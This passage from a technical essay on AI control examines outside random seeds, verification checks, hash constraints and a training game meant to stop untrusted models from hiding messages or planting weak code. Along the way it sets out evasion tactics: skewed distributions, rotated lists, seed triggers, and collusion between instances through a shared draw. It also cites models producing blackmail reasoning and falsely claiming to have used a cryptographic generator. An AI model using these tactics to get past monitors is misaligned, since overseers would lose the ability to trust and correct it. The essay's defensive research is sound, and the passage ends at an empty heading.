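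In the March 2026 revision, the formula for Theorem 5.2 gives 1 − h(0.98), the 0.86 bits per token noted earlier, where h is the binary entropy function. This is far more than Theorem 5.3 allows. The error seems to come from a general result about noisy channels. The formula treats the 98% of tokens outside the provider's control as wrong, but they are random to the receiver. If a one-bit signal were wrong 98% of the time, the receiver could reverse every bit and be right 98% of the time. A random bit is right half the time, so the signal is wrong only 49% of the time. Replacing 0.98 with 0.49 gives the earlier figure of 0.0003.

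For short answers, stopping the provider from choosing the seed matters more than tightening the check. At a limit of 0.02 bits per token, a 300-token answer can carry about 6 bits, and at 0.08 it can carry 24. Mächtle and colleagues showed that a freely chosen seed can carry 32 bits in a text of that length. The leeway from rounding grows with the length of the answer, while the seed's capacity stays at 32 bits. At 0.02 bits per token, the two are equal at 1,600 tokens.

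### Removing the noise

The leeway would disappear if the verifier could reproduce the provider's rounding exactly. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) found that this is usually possible with ordinary software. Most of the apparent random noise is repeatable and differs between runs only because the conditions differ.

Cankaya ran several model families in vLLM and Hugging Face's software on rented Nvidia processors, mostly with prompts of 10,000 tokens. Repeated runs agreed in every bit under the same conditions, even on different copies of the same processor. To recreate those conditions, the verifier needs to know:

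- the type of processor
- the exact weights, in the format the provider uses
- how the provider divides the model among several processors
- all software versions and any custom code
- the batch size at every step.

Normally, only the batch size changes while the model is running, and recording it takes one whole number per step. If the provider mixes requests still being read with ones already being answered, it must also record each request's status and length. The content of the other requests in the batch never made a difference.

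The exception was a group of kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic on a graphics processor. These kernels, used for models with weights compressed to integers, let parts of the processor add their results to a shared total in whatever order they finish. That order depends on temperature, memory traffic and other conditions that nobody can recreate. For this reason, Kimi-K2-Thinking gave different results on repeated runs. So did Qwen3-8B in one compressed format when Cankaya switched off a particular kernel, but its results became repeatable again with the kernel on.

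The verifier doesn't need the same hardware that ran the model. Cankaya wrote a program for ordinary processors that imitates the rounding of four types of Nvidia graphics processor. For Qwen3-4B, it reproduced the attention calculation at 4,000 tokens with no differences in 71 million intermediate values. It failed for one step on the H100 with very short texts, where Nvidia's software used a proprietary kernel. It doesn't yet cover models that send each token to a few of many specialised subnetworks, as most leading models do, but Cankaya expects the extension to be straightforward.

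Exact checking takes the verifier more computation. A processor rounds differently when it processes a finished text in one pass than when it generates the text one token at a time, so the single pass of the fixed-seed check can't match every bit. To check exactly, the verifier has to go through the answer step by step, feeding in the logged tokens, which loses most of the computation saved by using a single pass.

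Recording the batch size also doesn't stop the provider from choosing it. When a random draw falls near the boundary between two tokens, the provider could in principle add or remove another request from the batch to change the rounding, then keep whichever result gives the token it wants. An exact replay would reproduce that token. This is a small-scale form of seed grinding, so a check that relies on recorded batch sizes would need a rule for how the provider forms its batches.

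Batch-invariant kernels avoid the problem by adding numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. Cankaya reports that an early version from Thinking Machines Lab reduced throughput by about 20%, whereas the developers of DeepSeek-V4 describe the overhead of theirs as minimal. If that holds generally, providers have little reason to keep the noise. However, batch-invariant kernels also remove any trace of the batch size from the output, which is a drawback for inspectors who want to know whether a data centre is running undeclared work. Rinberg and colleagues suggest a partial remedy for the noise that needs no new kernels. The provider's software could use a fixed rule, such as alphabetical order, to choose between plausible tokens.

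Zero-knowledge proofs would let a provider prove that it computed an answer correctly without revealing the weights. They were very slow in the published figures that *DiFR* collected in late 2025. One system took 2,646 seconds per token for a 7-billion-parameter Llama model. Another, zkLLM, took 803 seconds to prove each pass through a 13-billion-parameter model, plus 986 seconds of preparation. At that rate, the proofs for a 2,000-token answer would take over 18 days, excluding preparation. Cankaya wrote in June 2026 that performance had improved significantly, but that the proofs still require repeatable arithmetic. A proof would also have to cover the draw from the seed, because a provider that proved only the probabilities could still pick the tokens itself.

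### How many outputs to check

The verifier needs to check only a random sample of the answers. If a share f of all answers is bad and the verifier checks k of them, the chance that the sample includes at least one bad answer is 1 − (1 − f)^k. If 1% of answers are bad, 459 checks give a 99% chance. Rinberg and colleagues give 460.

| Share of bad answers | Checks for a 99% chance of including one |
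|---|---|
| 10% | 44 |
| 1% | 459 |
| 0.1% | 4,603 |
| 0.001% | 460,515 |

The number of checks needed depends on the share of bad answers and hardly at all on the total, so a provider with a billion answers a day needs no more checks than one with a million. Cankaya estimates the computing power needed to check 3,200 answers a day from a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token, where each answer and its prompt total 6,000 tokens. The basic arithmetic would keep about three server processors busy, and reproducing a graphics processor's rounding would require at least ten times as much computing power.

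These figures assume that the verifier recognises every bad answer it checks. If it recognises only half of them, it needs 919 checks instead of 459. At a false-positive rate of 0.01% per token, 460 honest answers of 500 tokens each would produce about 23 flagged tokens, so one flagged token is weak evidence. The verifier may therefore want to see many bad answers before it accuses anyone. Rinberg and colleagues calculate that it needs 12,460 checks to have a 99% chance of including at least 100 bad answers when 1% are bad.

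The verifier must choose which answers to check after the provider has logged them, using randomness that the provider can't predict. Otherwise the provider could use the fixed seed only for the answers it expects the verifier to check.

Random checks work well against theft of a whole model, because the thief has to use a great many answers, but they work badly against a provider that needs only a few. If a provider hides a 256-bit encryption key in eight answers out of a million and the verifier checks 460 at random, the verifier has about a 0.4% chance of checking any of the eight. A provider that plants a security hole in a single program is even less likely to be caught.

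For work of that kind, the verifier should check every answer before anyone uses it, which is practical because the check takes a single pass. Rinberg and colleagues mention holding back outgoing text until it passes and generating it again if it fails. The second attempt should use the same seed, as with any other retry.

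## Does an outside seed constrain the model itself?

Even with an honest provider, an outside seed and a perfect check, the model has a lot of control over what it writes. The seed determines which token the software draws from the next-token distribution, but the model computes that distribution. In the earlier variable-name example, the random number 0.62 selects "sum" because "total" has a probability of only 0.5. If the model gives "total" a probability of 0.98, 0.62 selects "total", and so does almost any other number.

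The fixed-seed check detects tampering with the draw, but it can't detect a model that deliberately skews the distribution, because the verifier's copy of the model has the same skew. Rinberg and colleagues leave this kind of skewing outside their scheme.

### Eight programs and three hidden bits

Suppose a task has eight acceptable programs, numbered 0 to 7, and the model tries to send a 3-bit message Z through its choice of program, Y. All messages are equally likely, and a single draw picks the program. The receiver knows the numbering but not the seed. The number of bits that reach the receiver is the mutual information I(Z;Y). It equals the entropy of Y, a measure of how unpredictable the program is, minus the entropy of Y that remains once Z is known.

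If the model gives every program a probability of 1/8 whatever the message, both entropies are 3 bits and nothing gets through.

Now suppose the model puts 0.93 on the program whose number is the message and 0.01 on each of the other seven. Averaged over all messages, each program is still equally likely, so the first entropy is still 3 bits. For any given message, the entropy is

−0.93·log₂ 0.93 − 7 × 0.01·log₂ 0.01 = 0.097 + 0.465 = 0.56 bits.

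Each task therefore carries 3 − 0.56 = 2.44 bits of the message. With error correction, sending a 256-bit encryption key would take about 105 such tasks, compared with 86 for a model that has full control. The model could eliminate this small loss by increasing the 0.93 to 1.

### The cost of a public seed

A receiver who also knows the seed, S, gets I(Z;Y|S) bits, which is never less than I(Z;Y). There are two ways to split up what the program and the seed together reveal about the message:

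I(Z;S) + I(Z;Y|S) = I(Z;Y) + I(Z;S|Y)

An outside seed should be independent of the message, and if it is, the first term is zero. The last term cannot be negative, so I(Z;Y|S) is at least as large as I(Z;Y).

In the example, suppose the software uses the inverse probability transform, with the programs in numerical order along the interval from 0 to 1. In 86% of cases, the random number falls between 0.07 and 0.93, each message leads to its own program, and a receiver who knows the number can read all 3 bits. Otherwise, several messages lead to the same program, but the receiver knows which messages they are. The receiver learns 2.79 bits on average.

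| Probability of the intended program | Bits without the seed | Bits with the seed |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% (no skew) | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.60 | 1.47 |
| 93% | 2.44 | 2.79 |
| 100% | 3 | 3 |

Knowing the seed helps most when the skew is moderate, which is also what a model trying to avoid notice would prefer.

In a slightly different setup, the model can send a message without any skew. Suppose an outside source draws a number D from 0 to 7, and the model must submit the program at position D in a list that it wrote beforehand. To send the message 3, the model rotates the list so that position D holds program D + 3, going back to 0 after 7. Every program still has a probability of exactly 1/8, so someone who sees only the programs learns nothing about the message. A receiver who knows D subtracts it from the program's number and gets 3. The model can do this without knowing D, so making it write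 the list before the draw is not enough. The order would have to follow a rule that the model can't influence.

Rinberg and colleagues see a similar difference when the provider is the attacker. They expect well-designed steganography to come close to their general limit if both the sender and the receiver know the seed, but they are unsure how anyone would design a scheme for a receiver without it. A receiver usually also needs the model's probabilities to work out what the seed would have selected. Rinberg and colleagues describe two ways to get them. The attacker could hide the data in the answers of a smaller model that it has already stolen, so that the receiver can run that same model. The attacker could also train a small model on the larger model's answers to certain kinds of prompt, which would closely approximate the larger model's probabilities for those prompts. A later instance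 of the original model can compute the probabilities directly.

### Reasoning, length and a visible seed

A model may write thousands of tokens of reasoning before it answers, and it may have made its choice long before the answer begins. Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, stopped three open models after each reasoning step, made them answer, and measured the entropy of that answer. The entropy dropped abruptly, about a third of the way through the reasoning on easy problems and just over halfway on hard ones. The models often wrote more than 30% of their reasoning after they had found the answer. These problems had correct answers, so the pattern may be different when a model chooses freely.

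The seed can influence the answer during the reasoning, even if the distribution over answers is lopsided by the end. *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (2026) gives an example with two answers, each with a probability of 0.5 at the start. The first reasoning token is one of two equally likely options. One raises the first answer's probability to 0.9, and the other lowers it to 0.1. The average is still 0.5, but the draw of that token has already largely determined the answer. *Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (2026) defines the sequence of answer distributions, one for each point in the reasoning. To find out how much the answer depended on the seed, a verifier needs the distribution at the start, averaged over all the reasoning the model might write.

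A model can skew that distribution without any single token looking suspicious. If a design decision follows the majority of 101 independent choices in the reasoning, and each choice has a 60% chance of favouring the same option, the model will pick that option about 98% of the time.

Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) observed this kind of gradual build-up in *Thought Branches*. They gave a 14-billion-parameter model exam questions with a hint pointing to a wrong answer, and selected cases where it gave that answer without mentioning the hint. They then pasted more and more of the reasoning from those cases into the same question without the hint. The share of hinted answers usually rose gradually, with no jump at any one sentence.

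A single unfavourable draw need not stop a model either. In another experiment, Macar and colleagues took reasoning from a scenario in which models resort to blackmail, deleted sentences, and resampled from that point until the deleted idea stopped coming back. Statements about self-preservation disappeared after one to four attempts, but planning statements were harder to remove. A model with a settled preference among acceptable programs might return to its preferred program in the same way, although choosing between such programs is very different from choosing to blackmail someone.

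Banning written reasoning wouldn't necessarily make the choice more open. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) suppressed the reasoning of Olmo 3 models with 7 billion parameters. Accuracy fell on hard tasks, but the answers hardly became more varied.

The model also influences the length of its output, because the end-of-text marker is a token with its own probability. If any length from 401 to 464 words is acceptable, the choice of length can carry another 6 bits. If the random numbers depend only on position, adding a word before a decision also changes which number determines it. This helps the model only if it can predict the numbers.

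A model that sees the seed in its context may be able to predict the random numbers used to sample its tokens. If it knows that the next number is 0.62, it can ensure that "total" is sampled by raising that token's probability from 0.50 to 0.63, a change that would look unremarkable to a verifier. Deriving the numbers with a secret key prevents this, but the model could still use the seed as a trigger. It could submit the weak program only when the seed ends in 7, so that most reruns with other seeds would not produce it. The seed should therefore stay out of the model's context until the output is complete.

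### What the seed still achieves

An outside seed prevents the model from choosing the random numbers used for sampling. If the model assigns equal probability to eight programs, it can't determine which one the user gets, unless it controls something like the order of the list. To favor one program, it normally has to skew its probabilities, and a verifier with access to the model can look for the skew.

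The seed also makes runs repeatable. A verifier can rerun a logged request with a hundred new seeds, keeping everything else the same, to see what else the model might have written. If the seed isn't in the context and the log supplies any tool results, the model starts from exactly the same input as before, so nothing in that input shows that this is a test. Macar and colleagues point out that it isn't feasible to specify the full distribution over a model's possible reasoning, but resampling from chosen points gives estimates of the parts that matter.

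A skew is easy to find when there are only eight programs. Two runs of a uniform model produce the same program 12.5% of the time. If one program has a probability of 0.93 and the other seven have 0.01 each, two runs match 87% of the time. *Collision-based Testers are Optimal for Uniformity and Closeness* (2016) proves that counting these matches is as efficient as any test for uniformity, up to a constant factor. The number of samples required grows as √n/ε², where n is the number of possible outcomes and ε is the smallest departure from uniform that the test should detect. For eight programs and an ε of 0.25, √n/ε² is about 45. For an answer with 100 independent two-way choices, √n alone is about 10¹⁵.

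Finding a skew doesn't prove that the model is sending a message, because ordinary models also have favourites.

### Wording and substance

Another possible test measures the entropy of the model's choice. With eight acceptable programs, a receiver without the seed can learn at most 3 bits minus the average entropy of the choice for a given message. If that entropy is 2.9 bits, at most 0.1 bits can leak. This limit doesn't apply to a receiver who knows the seed, because a choice from the rotated list has the full 3 bits of entropy and still lets that receiver read the whole message.

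The test also has to measure randomness in the choice that affects security. Suppose that, among the eight programs, only those with a "while" loop make a break-in easier. A model that always uses "while" but picks the variable name and the order of the functions at random has 2 of the possible 3 bits of entropy. If the program also contains 20 other names with four acceptable options each, the maximum rises to 43 bits, and the model can reach 42 of them and still write the weak loop every time. Pfau and Irving raise this objection in *Unexploitable search* to training methods that reward entropy over tokens, because a model can earn the reward by varying its variable names.

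A model's answers can become more varied in wording but less varied in meaning, even when the model has no hidden aim. Karouzos and colleagues collected 16 answers to each prompt from successive versions of Olmo 3. On story prompts, a score for variety of wording rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in the final reasoning model, while a score for variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The stories still counted as distinct on a third score, based on whether they contradicted one another, so the result depends partly on how one measures variety of meaning.

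The test should count only acceptable answers, because a model also becomes less varied when it stops making mistakes. When Karouzos and colleagues looked only at correct outputs, 83% of the loss in variety remained on a benchmark for following precise instructions, but only 38% remained on a set of short programming tasks.

*Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) measures entropy over meanings by sampling several answers, grouping those that imply each other, and calculating the entropy of the groups. It does this to detect when a model is unsure, not when it is hiding something. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, found that the usual estimate is too low with ten samples, a typical number, because some groups never appear. Ten samples from eight equally likely programs give an average estimate of about 2.4 bits instead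 of the true 3, so a verifier might suspect an honest model of leaking 0.6 bits. McCabe and colleagues reduce the error by estimating how many groups are missing, much as ecologists estimate the number of unseen species. A verifier with access to the model can also calculate group probabilities from token probabilities instead of relying on counts alone, as *Mind the Unseen Mass* (2026) notes.

Even with better estimates, someone must still decide which answers belong in the same group. Two programs that add up the same invoices might count as equivalent even if only one has a security hole. Researchers disagree even about harmless text. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) gives examples of models repeatedly comparing time to a river in slightly different words. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, reply that time is one of the least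 varied topics. They add that the original paper used answers to unrelated prompts as its comparison, so much of the similarity came from answering the same question.

To detect sabotage, the verifier would have to group programs by the property that makes some of them dangerous, which it may not know. A model that can identify the verifier's groups can spread its answers evenly across them and still pick a weak program within each one.

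## How can a model be made to leave the choice to an outside draw?

Because the model computes the probabilities, an outside seed constrains it only if the model leaves more than one answer possible. The model could list several acceptable answers and let ordinary software use the seed to pick one. A verifier could also reject most acceptable answers by a random rule, or developers could train the model to spread its probability evenly across acceptable answers.

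### Picking from a list

For a task like the one with eight acceptable programs, the procedure would be:

1. The parties prepare a secret seed by one of the commit-then-reveal methods described earlier.
2. The model writes eight programs, and the provider logs a hash of the whole list.
3. The parties reveal the seed.
4. Ordinary software uses the seed to pick one program, and the user gets that one.

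The model can't predict which program the outside draw will pick, so it can't favour the weak one by skewing its probabilities at the last moment, though it still determines which programs are on the list.

| Weak programs among the eight | Chance in one task | Chance of at least one in ten tasks | Chance in all ten tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5% | 74% | 1 in 1.07 billion |
| 2 | 25% | 94% | 1 in 1.05 million |
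| 4 | 50% | 99.9% | 1 in 1,024 |
| 8 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Software has to make the draw, because models favor certain options even in their own lists. In *Gacha Decoding*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had models plan an answer as a series of decisions, such as the setting of a story and then its main character. At each step the model listed options and an outside generator picked one. They measured variety by the Vendi score, roughly the number of clearly different answers in a set. With 128 answers per prompt on open-ended chat, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 10.61 with the outside generator but 5.34 when it picked from its own lists, because it kept choosing options near the middle. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) reports that tuned models show a similar habit with numbers, avoiding the first option, the last option and round values.

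The model must also be required to use the draw. *Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026) gave six models a random number tool and told them the odds to use when choosing between two letters. They used the tool almost every time, and their average error fell from 15–19 percentage points to 3 or less. The models then played a game in which an opponent could profit from predictable choices, without being told what strategy to use. When one of the prizes was four or eight times the base amount, Gemma 4 used the tool in only 7% of decisions. Several of the models concluded in their reasoning that they should randomize, but then went on to justify a single choice.

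### Lists with stated probabilities

Verbalized Sampling asks the model to write several answers and give each a probability. Zhang, Yu and colleagues developed it in *Verbalized Sampling* (2025) to make creative writing less repetitive. They trace the repetition partly to the people who rate answers during training. In 6,874 pairs of answers with equal ratings for correctness, raters tended to prefer the one that an untuned model found more probable. When many answers are equally good, this preference decides among them. In their formula, training then raises each answer's original probability to a power γ greater than 1 and rescales the results to sum to 1. A γ of 2 has the same effect as halving the temperature.

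A model asked for one joke then gives the most typical joke, but if asked for five jokes with their probabilities, it gives the most typical list, which can contain quite different jokes. Jang and colleagues also found that models describe a distribution much better than they sample from it. In a poem test on a 70-billion-parameter model, Verbalized Sampling kept about 67% of the untuned model's variety, while a direct request kept 24%.

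Later comparisons are less favorable to Verbalized Sampling. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that it did about as well as, or slightly worse than, a plain request for many answers in one list. In tests by Geng and colleagues, the plain request often did better. *Creative Priming* (2026) reports that Verbalized Sampling lowered the quality score of GPT-5.4's answers from 89.7 to 85.2.

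Most of these experiments used every answer on the list, so they measured how varied the lists were, not how well the stated probabilities worked as odds for a draw. Zhang and colleagues, however, needed a single answer at each turn of a simulated conversation, so they tried drawing by the stated probabilities and drawing uniformly. Both worked in some settings. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives sample code that makes the weighted draw with an ordinary Python function. Replacing that function's random numbers with ones from a committed seed would take little work.

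An untrusted model can use the probabilities it states to steer the draw. It can list seven sound programs at 1% each and a weak one at 93%, and an honest draw will nearly always pick the weak one. Drawing uniformly or setting a low cap on each probability prevents this. However, an honest model can then no longer mark one answer as better, so every answer on the list has to be good enough to use.

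### What a verifier would have to check

If the software draws again whenever it picks a program that fails review, a model can list one weak program that works and seven that don't, and the user will always end up with the weak one. A single failing program should therefore void the whole list and count against the provider or the model.

The programs also have to differ in substance. Three copies of the weak program that differ only in their variable names would raise its chance of being drawn to three in eight. Software can easily spot identical text, but deciding which programs are equivalent raises the grouping problem described in the previous section.

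The order of the list can carry a message to a receiver who knows the seed, as in the earlier example of the rotated list. A simple fix is to hash the seed together with each program and pick the program with the lowest hash, so that the order doesn't affect which program is picked.

Controlling which answers the model leaves out is harder. Suppose there are 64 acceptable programs and the list has room for eight. The model can divide the 64 into eight groups of eight and submit the group whose number is its message. Whichever program the draw picks, a receiver can tell which group it came from and read 3 bits. If the list holds n different answers out of M acceptable ones and the draw is uniform, a receiver without the seed can learn at most log₂(M/n) bits. Here the draw removes 3 of the model's 6 bits of free choice. Removing a fourth bit would require a list of 16, and Zhang and colleagues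 found that quality drops when a model has to write too many answers at once.

The verifier could also add programs from a source it trusts, such as an older model. If the untrusted model supplies eight weak programs and the trusted source eight sound ones, the chance of drawing a weak program is one half on each task and 1 in 1,024 on all ten tasks. But this requires a trusted source that can do the task, and if its programs were just as good, there would be little reason to use the untrusted model.

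An auditor needs the seven losing programs to check the list. But together they can carry far more hidden information than the winning program, so no later instance of the model should be able to read them.

Writing eight full programs takes about eight times as much compute as writing one. It would take less compute to have the model list eight short plans, draw one at random and have the model write only that program, as *Gacha Decoding* does with its decisions. But the model then receives the result of the draw before it writes the program. If the plan specifies the loop and the position of the helper function, the model still chooses everything else. When there are several decisions, it also receives each result before it lists the options for the next one, so it can tailor later lists to earlier draws.

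### A lottery with committed randomness

de la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz (2026), in *Towards Selection as Power*, tested a lottery of this kind in February 2026. They work at the bank Grupo Santander, and their concern is that an AI agent can steer a decision by controlling which options people see. In their system, a fixed program draws up the candidates, so the agent can't leave out an option it dislikes. The agent scores each candidate and writes arguments for and against it. A separate program then discards weak candidates and holds a lottery weighted by the scores. An outside source commits to the lottery's random value before the scoring starts and reveals it only at the draw, which is meant to stop the agent from fitting its scores to the result.

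The experimenters ran 15 tasks from three financial settings against five attacks, then switched off or altered one safeguard at a time. They counted an attack as successful if it biased the resulting options without triggering a block. Attacks succeeded 45.3% of the time with every safeguard on, and at the same rate when the experimenters showed the agent the random value in advance. According to the paper's discussion, exposing the value measurably increased vulnerability, but the averages don't support this.

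The likely reason is that little was left to chance in the lottery, because the agent's scores had already narrowed the field and set the odds. With every safeguard on, the most favoured candidate was in the final selection more than 81% of the time on average. The most successful attack, at 83%, simply exaggerated the preferred candidate's scores. De la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz note that they made few runs of each combination and used a small pool of candidates, so the percentages are rough. The candidates were also ready-made descriptions of financial software, so the tests don't cover a model that writes its own list.

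### Random hash constraints

A verifier can also take away the model's free choice without seeing a list of answers. It picks a random hash function that maps every possible answer to k bits, and accepts only good answers that hash to zero. On average, one in 2^k good answers passes.

The idea comes from complexity theory. In 1986 Leslie Valiant and Vijay Vazirani used random hashing to cut a puzzle's many solutions down to one. The same year, Shafi Goldwasser and Michael Sipser used random hashing to let an untrusted prover convince a verifier that a set is large. The verifier picks a random hash function and a target value, and the prover has to present a member of the set that hashes to that value. Such a member is likely to exist if the set is large compared with the number of possible values, and unlikely to if the set is small.

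Hashing measures how much free choice the model has in the same way. Pfau and Irving explain in *Unexploitable search* that the verifier can raise k until the scores start to drop. If good answers disappear at around k = 20, the model had about a million (2^20) of them to choose from.

With eight acceptable programs and a 3-bit hash, one program passes on average, and the weak one passes one time in eight, but 34% of the time no program passes. The method works better when there are many good answers and very few bad ones. *How to safely use an optimizer* proves that if S answers are acceptable and D of them are dangerous, then with a k-bit hash the chance that any dangerous answer passes is at most D/2^k, and the chance that nothing passes is at most 2^k/S. With a trillion acceptable answers, 1,000 of them dangerous, a 25-bit hash keeps the chance of each failure below 1 in 29,000, even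 if the model searches perfectly. The verifier doesn't need a cryptographic hash function, only one that gives any two answers independent random values.

Those bounds assume that dangerous answers are rare. A commenter on the post objected that insecure systems are common because careless work normally produces them. The author replied that ordinary flaws are easier to defend against than flaws a clever adversary chooses. That seems fair, but in the example of the eight programs, the weak program still gets through as often as it would in a fair draw.

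A verifier can also go wrong by loosening the rule when the model submits no answer. A model that wants to submit a dangerous answer can pretend to find nothing until k is small enough to let one through. The post suggests giving the same problem to several different models and comparing the results, though it notes that they might all use the same trick.

Pfau and Irving reject hash constraints for a different reason, which is that the search takes too many attempts. A model that can only write answers and test them needs about 2^k attempts. For k = 10 that is 1,024, but for k = 1,000 it is about 10³⁰¹, and they expect k to reach the thousands in practice.

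A small k doesn't help the verifier, because the model can vary details that don't matter until the program satisfies the hash. Suppose a weak program has ten two-way choices that make no difference, such as whether a comment appears. That gives 1,024 versions with the same weakness, and there is a 63% chance that at least one passes a 10-bit hash. To control the choice that matters, the hash has to use up nearly all the freedom in how the program is written, including whitespace, comments and names.

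### Hashing block by block

Splitting the answer into blocks, each with its own small hash, would make the search take much less computation. Neither post tests this, so the following calculation is only a rough guide. It assumes a long program with 1,300 bits of free choice, spread evenly. In every row, the hash leaves about eight versions of each block.

| Number of blocks | Free choice per block | Hash per block | Cost compared with writing once | Total bits left | Chance that some block has no version that passes |
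|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,300 bits | 1,297 bits | about 10³⁹⁰ | 3 | 0.03% |
| 100 | 13 bits | 10 bits | 1,024 | about 300 | 3.3% |
| 260 | 5 bits | 2 bits | 4 | about 780 | 2.6% |

Using blocks therefore avoids the exponential computation. But each block needs some slack, or an honest model will often get stuck, and this slack adds up across blocks. With 100 blocks, there is still enough for the model to send a 256-bit encryption key in one program.

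Blocks do even less against sabotage. Suppose half the versions of one 13-bit block use the "while" loop that makes a break-in easier. About eight versions pass the hash, and about four of those use the weak loop, so the model can choose the weak loop 98% of the time. A stricter hash would lower that percentage but also leave many blocks with no version that passes.

Real programs are even harder to handle, because some blocks have only one sensible version, which a 10-bit hash would reject 1,023 times out of 1,024. The verifier would have to set k separately for each block, and it would often have to trust the model's claim that no version passed. If the verifier knew that the choice of loop was the dangerous one, it could hash only that choice, but it could just as well draw the loop itself and tell the model which one to use.

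### Rewarding variety in training

Developers could instead train the model to leave its choices open, for instance by adding an entropy bonus to its score. If eight programs score equally well, the best strategy is then to give each a probability of one eighth. Generative flow networks, or GFlowNets, similarly learn to produce each answer with a probability proportional to its reward. Pfau and Irving point out that a perfectly trained GFlowNet would have no room for hidden information.

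They don't expect training to reach that point, because finding the best such policy is usually intractable. A model that falls short of it can get most of an entropy bonus by varying its variable names, as the previous section described. Sampling programs in proportion to their scores also lowers quality. If eight excellent programs score 1 and 800 mediocre ones score 0.5, the network produces a mediocre one 98% of the time. Raising all scores to the tenth power first would cut this to about 9% and keep the eight equally likely.

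Training for variety can make a model's replies more varied. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) shows four replies from Llama-3.3-70B to a request for a number from 1 to 100. Before the training, the model picked 53 every time. Afterwards it picked 53, 73, 67 and 53. In three of the four new replies, the model also claimed that a cryptographically strong generator had produced the number, although nothing in the prompt offered one. A model's account of how it made a choice is therefore poor evidence that an outside draw took place.

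Other training methods let the user control the variety of a model's answers. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) trains a model with special "mode" tokens that call up different kinds of answer, and *PRISM* (2026) makes several correct kinds of answer available through a controllable sampling interface. An outside seed could pick the mode, which would take that part of the choice away from the model. Both methods are designed for variety, not security, and an untrusted model could still learn to put the same weakness in every mode.

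### The randomization game

Pfau and Irving propose a training game between two models, Alice and Bob. Alice writes the answers, and Bob tries to show that she could have answered differently.

1. Bob sees the request and secretly chooses a classifier, a rule that labels every possible answer "evil" or "not evil". The labels need not have anything to do with real harm.
2. Alice writes an answer.
3. If the classifier labels it "not evil", Alice wins.
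4. If the classifier labels it "evil", Bob wins only if he can produce an answer that scores about as well and is "not evil".

The game is zero-sum. With eight equally good programs, Bob does best by labelling all but one of them "evil" and choosing the exception at random. Alice does best by choosing uniformly, which gives her a one in eight chance of hitting the exception. If she puts 0.93 on her favourite and 0.01 on each of the others, Bob leaves one of the others unlabelled and she wins only 1% of the time. When Bob plays his best, her chance of winning equals the probability of her least likely good program, so training her to win pushes her towards a uniform choice. The post's proof sketch works only if Bob labels all but one answer "evil", although its notation could suggest that he labels only one.

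The game's main attraction is that Bob doesn't have to know which program is weak or what hidden aim Alice might have. To get from a uniform choice to a safety claim, Pfau and Irving add the symmetric solutions assumption, which is that near every bad output there is a good one with a similar visible score. They have in mind flaws that could be removed without affecting the rest of the work. They conclude that at least half of Alice's outputs are good. That conclusion also requires each bad output to have its own good partner. If seven weak programs are all close to the same sound one, a uniform choice among the eight picks a weak program seven times in eight.

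Even a guarantee of one half helps only against some plans. A plan that needs a weakness in all ten programs would succeed once in 1,024 attempts, but at least one weak program would almost certainly get through, which is enough for other plans.

Pfau and Irving acknowledge that, with unlimited computing power, the game has the same solution as entropy training. They hope it will do better in practice because Bob can use a much smaller set of classifiers. Each could be a short prompt, such as "use a 'for' loop". An answer counts as "evil" if the prompt makes it less likely, for instance according to a model without instruction tuning. No short prompt describes an arbitrary renaming of variables, so Alice would gain nothing from shuffling names. They argue that training could be exponentially faster than with an entropy bonus on tokens if short prompts can describe every property that matters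 for safety. However, adding Bob creates a new risk, because he and Alice could cooperate to keep certain answers out of the training if they share a hidden aim.

### Objections to the game

The most serious objection in the comments is that the game could make a good model worse. Suppose the short prompts do single out harmful properties, so that one classifier labels weak programs "evil". The set will presumably also contain the opposite classifier, which labels sound programs "evil". If Alice always writes sound programs, Bob wins by using that one. With only those two classifiers, Alice has to keep Bob guessing, so her best strategy is to write a weak program half the time, even if she would otherwise never write one.

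An author replied that most good answers are harmless, so a model that is always nice is already close to the ideal distribution. The commenter answered that this argument relies on the distribution over all answers, which the small set of classifiers was supposed to replace. The author agreed that the restricted case is significantly different, but expected Bob to prefer narrow classifiers such as "must draw on paper X", most of which have nothing to do with safety. An Alice with a hidden aim would then find it hard to pursue that aim in every task.

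The author also separated three goals for the game. It might stop Alice from ignoring whole types of answer, stop her from choosing flaws that all serve one aim, or make flaws of any kind rare. The author doubted that it could make backdoors in code rare. Since a single backdoor can be enough, this doubt concedes much of the objection. The game looks more promising against hidden messages and slow sabotage, which depend on many choices fitting together.

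The commenter preferred to keep the model close to human behaviour. In this scheme, a person continues a partly finished piece of the model's work, and developers train a second model to imitate such continuations. They then penalise the main model for its KL divergence from the imitator. This penalty directly discourages actions that no human would take, whereas the game only spreads the model's choices.

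The penalty would have to be strict. If human programmers would write the weak program one time in eight, a model that always writes it has diverged by 2.08 nats. Over a 500-token program, that averages only 0.004 nats per token, which a modest gain in score could outweigh.

The author thought such a penalty would be worth adding, but objected that the method needs a steady supply of skilled human work and keeps the model near human ability. The author did not want to depend on either condition for AI research by systems at or above human level. The author was also open to replacing the human imitator with an untuned model, but the commenter worried that such a model might have hidden aims or be much less capable than people.

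An experiment could settle some of this. The author suggested training a model to imitate code with known vulnerabilities, then putting it through the game and counting the steps until the rate of vulnerabilities returns to normal. If the number of steps grew only in proportion to the number of bad examples, the author would be fairly confident that the method was useful. The author also promised an evaluation protocol and datasets, but nobody seems to have published a test of the game since.

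## Can instances collude through shared randomness?

Leaving a choice to an outside random draw does not always prevent several instances from colluding. In the earlier example of the two-part program, instances that can see the same draw can open the security hole every time instead of one time in eight. How much a shared draw helps colluding instances depends on who else can see it and who knows how they plan to use it.

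### What a shared die is worth

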